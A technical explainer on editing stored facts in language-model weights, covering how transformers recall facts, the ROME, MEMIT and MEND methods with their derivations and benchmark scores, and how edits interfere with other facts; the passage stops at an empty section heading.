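# Side effects of editing stored facts in the weights of language models

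## How a language model stores facts and what an edit should change

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a language model's answer to a factual question without retraining the model. Many editing methods change the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that stay fixed while it runs. A weight edit adds a small, computed change to one or a few weight matrices so that the model, for example, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) name the main uses: keeping a model up to date, removing sensitive information and fixing single mistakes.

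A language model uses the same weights to store and recall many facts. An edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower can therefore also change what the model produces about the Louvre, or about something unrelated to Paris.

### One prompt through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that turns a text into a prediction of the next word. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models on which much of the editing research ran, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.) A lookup table gives each token a starting vector. That vector is the beginning of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds something. Write h for the residual stream of one token, a for the output of attention and m for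 the output of the MLP layer. At layer l the rule is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

GPT-2 XL has 48 such layers and GPT-J has 28.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds a weighted mix of their information to the token's vector. In "Eiffel Tower", the vector at "Eiffel" therefore holds no information from "Tower", and the last token of the name is the first whose vector can represent the whole name.

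The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. Apart from some normalisation, it computes m = W₂ f(W₁x), where x is the token's current vector. The matrix W₁ expands x, typically to four times its length, the function f suppresses negative entries, and the matrix W₂ returns the result to the original length. Most fact edits change W₂.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "in", into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. An unedited model gives "Paris" the highest probability.

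### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of W₁ detects some pattern in the text. Each detector has a partner vector in W₂, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the detector fires. To test their proposal, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 detectors in a 16-layer model and collected, for each, the 25 stretches of text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every detector. One in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer fired on text about television shows.

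The partner vectors were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a vector's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of its strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. It is also wrong to picture each fact as stored in one neuron, because a layer's output combines many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 detectors, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it.

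*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) takes a coarser view, which much of the later editing work has kept. The key is the whole vector that enters W₂, usually read at the last token of the subject's name, and it indicates which subject the model is processing. The value is the vector that W₂ returns for that key, and it carries the information the model retrieves about the subject. (In the 2020 paper, a "key" is instead a row of W₁.) On this view, W₂ stores many facts at once, in the sense that W₂k ≈ v holds for many pairs of key k and value v. An edit is a small change to W₂ that makes it return a new value for one key.

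### From the subject to the answer

The model predicts "Paris" at "in", so a value at "Tower" has to reach that position to affect the prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by switching off parts of the computation and checking what stopped working.

Early MLP layers first add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. As this vector passes up through the layers, it comes to encode many of the subject's attributes. For "Iron Man", the words it pointed to most strongly included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the output of the early MLP layers cut the share of such related words by about 88%, while deleting the attention output cut it by less than 30%. Information about the relation ("is in") then travels to the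 final token. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's queries, at least one attention output had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs.

The enrichment step matters most for editing because the vector that an edit rewrites holds far more information about the Eiffel Tower than which city it is in, and the edit could damage any of that information.

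This account fits the older GPT models best. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen models store factual associations more in attention than in the MLP layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that, for most of the facts it examined, at least one alternative set of layers is enough to retrieve the answer. If so, a model edited at one layer may still retrieve "Paris" through other layers. However, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats probing and editing studies as strong evidence that models store facts in the MLP layers.

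### Superposition and steering

Researchers often describe these vectors in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is a city" or "is French", that corresponds to a direction in the vector space. When several features are present, the model adds their directions. If the directions are perpendicular, later layers can read each feature without interference from the others. But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

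*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, with a network of three neurons. The network can give each of three features its own axis, but with six it must either drop some or let their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly active too. Even if six lines through a point in three dimensions are spread as evenly as possible, any two of them cross at about 63 degrees, so a reading of one feature picks up about 45% of another. Interference can be much weaker in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

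*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) may explain why training produces such an arrangement. The researchers trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, and the nonlinear function can filter out faint false signals, so the benefit of extra storage outweighs the noise. Facts about particular subjects are presumably very sparse in this sense, as almost no text mentions the Eiffel Tower. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear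 how much of this carries over to real networks; Hu and colleagues have since measured overlap between stored facts in several model families.

A sparse autoencoder can separate overlapping features. It is a separately trained network that represents each of a model's internal vectors using a few active features out of many. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that these features were easier to interpret than individual neurons.

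Because features are represented as directions, a model can also be steered by adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs. This is called activation steering. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model behaves as before when the vector is not added. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes the vector by running the model on contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of internal vectors from the other.

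### What an edit should do, and how researchers score it

Researchers usually write a fact to be edited as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). An edit replaces the object. The edited model should give the new answer, do so however the question is worded, reflect the consequences of the change, and otherwise behave as before. Each of these four aims has its own measure.

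| Measure | Other names | What it measures | Example after the Rome edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | efficacy, reliability | whether the edited question gets the new answer | "The Eiffel Tower is in": Rome |
| Generalisation | paraphrase score | share of reworded versions that get the new answer | "Where would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower?": Rome |
| Portability | (none in common use) | share of questions about consequences that get the answer which now follows | "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?": Italy |
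| Locality | specificity, neighbourhood score | share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same | "The Louvre is in": Paris |

*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced portability, the newest of the four. Portability tests whether the edit holds when the subject is called by another name, whether it holds in reverse (from object to subject), and whether the model can use it in one further step of reasoning. A typical one-step case, from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), is to edit who the US president is and then ask for the president's party.

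CounterFact, one of the two most widely used test sets, was built by Meng and colleagues and has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The prompt for the edit is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and a reworded version is "Gazi University is headquartered in". To test locality, the record has ten prompts about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the model should still answer Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because they share the old answer and the model represents them similarly, so damage is most likely to show there.

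The other set, zsRE (for "zero-shot relation extraction"), comes from question answering and contains only true facts. In a sample record, the target answer is 1958, the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service. The record includes one rewording and one unrelated question, about when the Wave Hill walk-off (a strike in Australia) ended. The unrelated question is chosen at random, so it detects little of the damage an edit does. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL on single facts lowered the locality score only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact. A good locality score on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

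CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would actually give a third answer. The neighbourhood score uses the reverse comparison. The unedited GPT-2 XL scores only 78.1% on it, so edited versions should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. Hase and colleagues add that almost all evaluations replace true answers with false ones, although earlier work found this easier than correcting mistakes. A method meant for corrections may therefore look better on CounterFact than it would in use.

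Tests can also distort results when an answer has more than one token. Many use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the later ones. The Wave Hill answer is "16 August 1975", and a model that gets "16" wrong still receives "16" before it predicts "August". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with free generation, in which the model continues from its own output. Scores fell for every method, and most for the weaker ones, so older success rates are probably too high. Some newer work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), treats free generation as a core measure.

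### What should follow from a false fact

People can fairly easily agree on what a rewording is, or that the Red Crescent should stay in Ankara. Portability is harder to agree on, because someone has to decide what follows from the edit. *SAKE* (2025), which presents its own editing method, calls it an implicit but crucial objective that all directly connected knowledge should change along with the fact. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. It seems to follow that the tower is in Italy. But the model also stores the tower's location as France, so moving Rome to France would restore consistency too. Nobody wants that, but nothing in the edit rules it out. The edit also doesn't settle whether Paris still built the tower for its 1889 fair, or whether someone moved it afterwards.

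Hase and colleagues argue that gaps like these are common. They see model editing as a form of belief revision, a problem philosophers have studied for decades without settling, and they list twelve open problems. If one learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and there is no accepted rule for choosing among these possibilities. If the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear what the Apollo missions brought back. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source, evidence or conversation to help interpret it.

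Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right answer is known. They generated 204 million tokens of text about entities from the database Wikidata, with built-in dependencies (where a person studied makes some occupations more likely), and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after each edit. Accuracy on the edited statements reached 100%, and accuracy on other subjects barely changed. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model got that answer right 1% of the time. In one case, editing where a person studied should have changed the model's answer for their occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The study tested one editing method on a tiny model, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger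 one might do better.

Whether a model *ought* to draw such inferences depends on whether norms of coherence apply to it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that these norms apply only to some models. On their account, contradictory beliefs are a fault because they can't all be true, and a false belief is defective. This standard doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict text, because its training text contains contradictions and reproducing them is part of the task. Once developers tune a model for truthfulness, for instance with human ratings, representing the truth becomes part of the function of its internal states, and coherence norms begin to apply. An edit changes such a model from outside rather than through a rational response to evidence, but Hofweber and colleagues hold that the resulting state should still be coherent.

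If they are right, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which learned only to predict text, break no norm of rationality when their outputs place the tower in both Rome and France. An engineer may still want consistency from them for practical reasons. But a portability score then measures agreement with the inferences that a test set's makers happened to choose. A low score can mean either that the edit failed to spread or that the expected answer was open to dispute.

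## How a fact is rewritten in the weights

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022, in the same paper as CounterFact, and much of the later work on fact edits extends it or uses it as a baseline. ROME changes a single matrix, the W₂ of one MLP layer, and takes about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it needs a layer to change, a key that stands for the Eiffel Tower and a value that makes the model answer "Rome". A formula then gives the change to the matrix.

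### Choosing the layer

Meng and colleagues chose the layer with causal tracing, which estimates how much each internal vector contributes to a correct answer. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves every internal vector. For the second run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise makes the subject barely identifiable, and the probability of "Paris" drops. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter restores one saved vector at one token and one layer. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

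Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points. Vectors at the prompt's final token in the top layers also had a strong effect, as expected. Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The MLP effect was strongest in the middle layers, and they chose layer 18 of 48 for the edits.

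These are averages, and individual facts can differ from them. When GPT-2 XL recalled that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo, the vector at "Mitsubishi" mattered but the one at "Electric" hardly did.

### The key and the value

ROME reads the key at "Tower" in layer 18. The key varies a little with the text before the name, so ROME runs the model with different short random texts in front of the name and averages the resulting keys to get kₑ. Meng and colleagues used twenty of these prefixes, each five or ten tokens long. Without them, the combined score for success, generalisation and locality fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

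The model computes the key at "Tower", before it processes "is in", so the same key arises when someone asks who built the tower or how tall it is. The new value will therefore affect those answers too.

No formula gives the value. ROME finds it by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that each reduce an error measure, or loss. It replaces the MLP layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector, lets the rest of the model run, and adjusts the trial vector. The weights stay fixed during this search. The loss has two parts:

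- the negative logarithm of the probability of "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", averaged over the random prefixes
- the distance between the model's original and current predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a"

The second part protects the subject's identity. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to penalise any trial vector that makes the model stop describing the Eiffel Tower as a tower. But the divergence is computed on only one prompt, so the subject's identity can still change. After an edit stating that Microsoft developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

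The search ends after 20 steps, or sooner if the loss falls to 0.05. At that loss, the new answer has a probability of at least about 95%. The unedited model assigned the right answer an average probability of only 27%, even for facts it had learned, so ROME makes the new answer far more probable than the model's existing facts were.

### Deriving the update

The matrix now has to return the new value, vₑ, for the key kₑ and should otherwise change as little as possible. Write W for the current W₂. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys of everything the layer already stores, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that training has left W as the matrix that minimises ‖WK − V‖², the total squared error over all these pairs. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

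WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that solves the same problem with one condition added:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵkₑ = vₑ

The usual method for a minimum under a condition, Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown vector Λ and changes the first equation to

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkₑᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V, which is fortunate because nobody knows V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λkₑᵀ, and so

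Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ

The condition fixes Λ. Multiplying both sides by kₑ gives vₑ = Wkₑ + Λ(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). Write δ for the value shift vₑ − Wkₑ, the difference between the value the edit wants and the one the model now gives. Then Λ = δ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ), and the complete update is

Ŵ = W + δ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The column vector δ is the amount that the layer must add to its output at "Tower" to change the answer from Paris to Rome. The dot product of the row vector (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ with an input's key sets how much of δ the layer adds for that input. The denominator scales this product so that the Eiffel Tower's key gets exactly δ. Other keys that overlap with it get a fraction of δ, which is how an edit affects other facts.

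The matrix C records which directions are common among the layer's keys, and C⁻¹ shrinks those directions. Suppose keys had only two entries, and in ordinary text the first is usually large and the second usually small. C might then be a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. For an edit with the key (1, 1), the row after scaling is about (0.01, 0.99), so the edit depends almost entirely on the second entry. The layer's output for an ordinary key such as (1, 0) changes by about 1% of δ, whereas without C it would change by half of δ.

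Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, so C has to be estimated. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys from all kinds of tokens, not just names. The overall scale of C doesn't matter, because it cancels between numerator and denominator. The choice of text affects the edit, because the update gives the most weight to preserving the layer's output for keys that are common in Wikipedia, and a fact with a rare kind of key gets little protection.

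A matrix made by multiplying one column by one row has rank one, which gives the method its name. In GPT-2 XL, W₂ has about 10 million entries and the edit can change all of them, but the whole change can be described with 8,000 numbers. Whatever the input, the edit can only move the layer's output forwards or backwards along δ. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form can also reveal which layer someone has edited.

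The code that Meng and colleagues released departed slightly from the formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key in some places and the key without prefixes in others, which proved serious when people applied many edits in a row. For single edits made separately to GPT-2 XL, correcting the inconsistency barely changed the average scores. Generalisation fell from 96.4% to 95.8% and locality rose from 75.8% to 76.4%.

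### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME's condition covers one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method they named MEMIT. It drops the strict condition and minimises one sum, the squared errors on the old keys plus the squared errors on the new ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are their value shifts, the solution is

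Ŵ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. λ is in effect the assumed number of old keys, so a larger λ gives the old knowledge more weight against the new. A typical value is 15,000.

The connection with ROME is easiest to see for a batch of one, where the formula reduces to

Ŵ = W + δ(C₀⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (1 + kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ)

This is ROME's update with an extra 1 in the denominator. Because of that 1, the edited key gets less than the full δ, and the shortfall grows with λ. MEMIT's edit is therefore slightly incomplete, but it causes less disturbance elsewhere. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, with memorisation as a strict equality in ROME and as a squared-error term in MEMIT.

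MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. Causal tracing of GPT-J pointed to layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT first searches for a vector that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that vector, runs the model again, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. The reruns are necessary because each edit changes the keys that later layers receive. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used several layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

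### Fine-tuning and MEND

The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the model, only on the new sentence, until it gives the new answer. Plain fine-tuning has no mechanism to preserve other facts. A constrained version limits how much each weight can change.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition). MEND keeps the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would move the weights, but trains a second network to improve it. For one token and one MLP matrix, the gradient too is a column times a row, with the error at the matrix's output as the column and the vector at its input as the row. The second network takes these two vectors and returns altered versions, whose product becomes the weight edit. Working with the two vectors rather than the full matrix keeps the second network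 small enough to train on one GPU in less than a day, even for models with more than 10 billion weights.

The second network learns from a large set of practice edits. Its loss is lower when the edited model gives the new answer to a reworded question, and higher when the edit changes the model's predictions on a randomly chosen, unrelated input. ROME uses C to protect old knowledge, whereas MEND learns from examples what to preserve. When Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on GPT-J, 88% of edits succeeded, against 80% with fine-tuning, and the edits did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. In one of the failures they list, an edited small question-answering model correctly named Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico but also named him as vice president.

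### The original scores

Meng's group tested all these methods on CounterFact. The figures below are percentages for GPT-J. Those for single edits come from the ROME paper and those for 10,000 edits from the MEMIT paper.

| Edits | Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | none (unedited model) | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| One | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| One | constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
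| One | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| One | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| 10,000 | none (unedited model) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| 10,000 | fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| 10,000 | MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 | ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

For single edits, every method produces the new answer almost every time, but the methods differ in how they affect rewordings and neighbouring subjects. Fine-tuning carries the new answer over to rewordings but also to most neighbouring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning spares the neighbours but fails on half the rewordings. ROME was the first to do well on both, though it lost about four points of locality. For example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. After the MEND edit, the model also assigned medicine to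 Robert Millikan, another physicist. After the ROME edit, it still assigned him to astronomy, the same wrong answer it had given before the edit.

At 10,000 edits, MEND scored high on locality only because it had left the model practically unchanged. Fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to write, which these three columns don't measure. MEMIT kept nearly all the edits but lost about ten points of locality, so even the best method of 2022 did noticeable harm at that scale. Some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, were also harder to edit with MEMIT than others.

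Automatic scores also do not capture everything about a single edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME to texts from models edited with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

### Does causal tracing find the right layer?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of the causal tracing results, because edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects. But that comparison averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also work for individual facts, so an edit at layer 6 should succeed more readily when tracing places that fact at layer 6.

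Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing where a model stores a fact does not show which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine different layers. Many of the facts were traced to layers outside those that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

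The headline figure is limited as evidence because a method that succeeds almost everywhere leaves tracing little to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored generalisation and locality instead, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, zsRE, MEMIT or constrained fine-tuning. They also tried tasks for which a fact's location ought to matter more, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all the tasks and methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. Both models are small by current standards, and the prompts were short factual sentences.

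The result suggests that causal tracing doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact, and that a successful edit at some layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there. But ROME still does better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, and its scores don't depend on the reason for choosing layer 18. Tracing may also correctly show where information about a subject travels as the model runs, which Hase and colleagues argue is a different question from where to intervene.

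They suggested that an edit overrides the fact by adding enough to the residual stream at one layer to outweigh what five or ten other layers have contributed. This would fit the evidence that models can retrieve a fact through more than one set of layers. They left the idea for others to test.

### One mask that reverses most edits

If edits override old facts, the old facts should still be in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for them by switching off parts of the edited matrix, W₂. Their mask is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as W₂. Each zero sets the matching weight to zero rather than restoring its value before the edit, so the mask cannot simply undo the change.

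They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. They trained it to make the original answer more likely than the new one, to remove no more than about 10% of the weights, and to keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. If each edit worked through its own set of weights, a shared mask should fail on these.

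Masking reversed most of the edits. Before masking, the original answer ranked above the new one in at most 7% of cases. After masking, it did so for ROME edits in 82% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 79% in Llama-3.2 and 68% in Qwen-2.5, where the mask had to remove 15% of the weights. Masks for MEMIT reversed 70% to 78% of edits, although they covered only one of the several layers that MEMIT had changed. The ROME masks also worked on kinds of fact absent from their training, but less well in Llama-3.2, where the rate fell to 59%. That mask was probably partly specific to the relations it was trained on.

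In GPT-2 XL, the average change ROME made at the positions the mask removed was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix, so the mask did not target the most-changed weights. Removing the most-changed weights also reverses edits, but reversing 90% of them required removing 30% of the matrix.

Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer pushed the edited models towards the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's push towards the new answer was about 35 times as large as its normal push towards the old one. Attention in later layers then added far more than usual, while the later MLP layers behaved much as they had before the edit. In Llama-3.2, the increase in attention's contribution came later, at layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit puts such a strong signal into the residual stream that attention picks it up at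 the expense of the original fact, which stays in the model. ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer about 95% likely, so a strong signal is to be expected.

The evidence that old answers survive an edit is strong, since a mask trained on other facts is unlikely to have supplied them. The explanation of attention's role is less certain. Holmov and colleagues changed an MLP matrix and then observed a surge in attention, but any strong signal at the subject's last token might have caused it. They also infer that edits need the masked weights, because ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was active during editing. But more than a third of the edits still worked, and some of the others may have failed because the mask also removes a tenth of the original matrix.

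If an edit only covers up the old fact, that would explain why other facts that follow from the edit so rarely change with it. ROME attaches its signal to the key for "Eiffel Tower", so a prompt that reaches the same fact by another route may never trigger that signal. For example, Meng and colleagues noted that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

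## Why an edit reaches other facts: overlapping keys and values

A ROME edit shifts the value of every fact whose key overlaps with the edited fact's key, by a fraction of the intended shift δ. Hu and colleagues derived this fraction and measured it in eleven models. They attribute it to superposition, which they call "the fundamental reason" why models break down under repeated editing. The derivation is sound, but the conclusion needs several qualifications.

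### The interference coefficient

Let kₑ be the key of the edited fact and kⱼ the key of some other fact j. Before the edit, the layer returns Wkⱼ for fact j, and afterwards it returns Ŵkⱼ. With ROME's formula for Ŵ, the difference is

Ŵkⱼ − Wkⱼ = p δ, where p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The number p is the interference coefficient. If p is 0, the layer's output for fact j stays the same. If p is 1, the output gets the full shift intended for the Eiffel Tower, and if p is −0.2, it moves a fifth as far in the opposite direction. The formula is exact for ROME because the model computes a layer's keys before it applies W₂, so editing W₂ does not change them. It is only approximate for MEMIT, because MEMIT's denominator contains an extra 1 and its edits to lower layers change the keys in higher ones.

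A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, so that each value equals its key. The edited fact has the key (1, 1) and the value shift (0, 2), and the other fact has the key (1, 0). If all directions are equally common in ordinary text, C is also the identity, and

p = (1×1 + 1×0) / (1×1 + 1×1) = 0.5

The other fact moves by (0, 1), half the intended shift. Now suppose that the first direction is more common, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then C⁻¹kₑ is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and the update to W is

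[[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]]

The edited key still gets (0, 2), but the other key gets only (0, 0.4). The coefficient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 because the edit now relies less on the direction the two keys share.

Leakage is not symmetric. If someone edits the fact with key (1, 0) instead, the coefficient for the fact with key (1, 1) is 1 under either version of C, and the whole shift reaches it. The reason is easier to see after whitening, which multiplies every key by C^(−1/2) so that all directions become equally common. With k̃ for a whitened key and θ for the angle between two of them,

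p = cos θ × |k̃ⱼ| / |k̃ₑ|

The angle between the two keys is the same whichever fact is edited, but the ratio of their lengths is inverted. In the second version of the example, the whitened keys are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), with lengths of about 1.12 and 0.5. An edit to a fact with a short whitened key therefore leaks strongly into facts with long ones, and p can exceed 1.

When someone applies n edits in a row, each contributes its own term, and the value of fact j ends up displaced by

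Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, summed over edits i = 1 to n

If fact j is one of the edited facts, only later edits affect it, so the most recent edit is intact and the first has been disturbed by all the others. Each δᵢ is measured from the matrix left by the earlier edits, so edit i must also undo any change they made to the output for its own key.

### Can an edit spare an overlapping fact?

Hu and colleagues argue that lossless editing requires p to be 0 for every pair of facts, so any overlap rules it out. This holds for ROME's formula but not for matrix edits in general. In the small example, the update [[0, 0], [0, 2]] gives the key (1, 1) its full shift and the key (1, 0) none, although they are only 45 degrees apart. Such an update exists whenever the edited key is not a weighted sum of the keys to be preserved. ROME approximates it if C gives the first direction enough weight. If C is diagonal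 with entries c and 1, p is 1/(1 + c), which approaches zero as c grows. Null-space projection, one of the later repairs, is the limiting case.

Some leakage is unavoidable once the preserved keys fill the whole space. The matrix W₂ in GPT-J takes vectors with 16,384 entries, so at most 16,384 keys can be linearly independent, and the model presumably stores more facts than that. Hu and colleagues are right that leakage is unavoidable in this case, but the cause is a shortage of dimensions rather than the angle between any two keys.

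A leak also does not have to change an answer. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on how much an unrelated fact's key can overlap with the edited key before the fact's answer changes. The limit is higher if the model gives the existing answer a much higher probability than other answers, and lower if the edit's value is large. The paper also derives a lower limit for other wordings of the edited subject, whose keys must overlap enough with the edited key to trigger the new answer. Both limits rely on the simplifying assumption that the edited layer affects the output through a single attention layer. But they show why an editing method cannot simply minimise overlap, since generalisation depends on the same coefficient as leakage.

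Yan and colleagues then measured overlap in Llama-2-7B, on a scale where the edited key scores 1. When they rephrased the subject (for example, "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), the overlap generally fell below 0.4. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, it ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. Rephrasing the subject in the question also cut ROME's success rate from 100% to 61%.

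They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys that overlapped strongly with subjects from CounterFact. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was one ending in "The Toyota Celica". These are the worst cases from a very large search, so they do not show how often such overlaps occur. Still, an edit to a fact about a basketball player can apparently fail to carry over to another form of his name, yet affect a different player.

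### Measurements in eleven models

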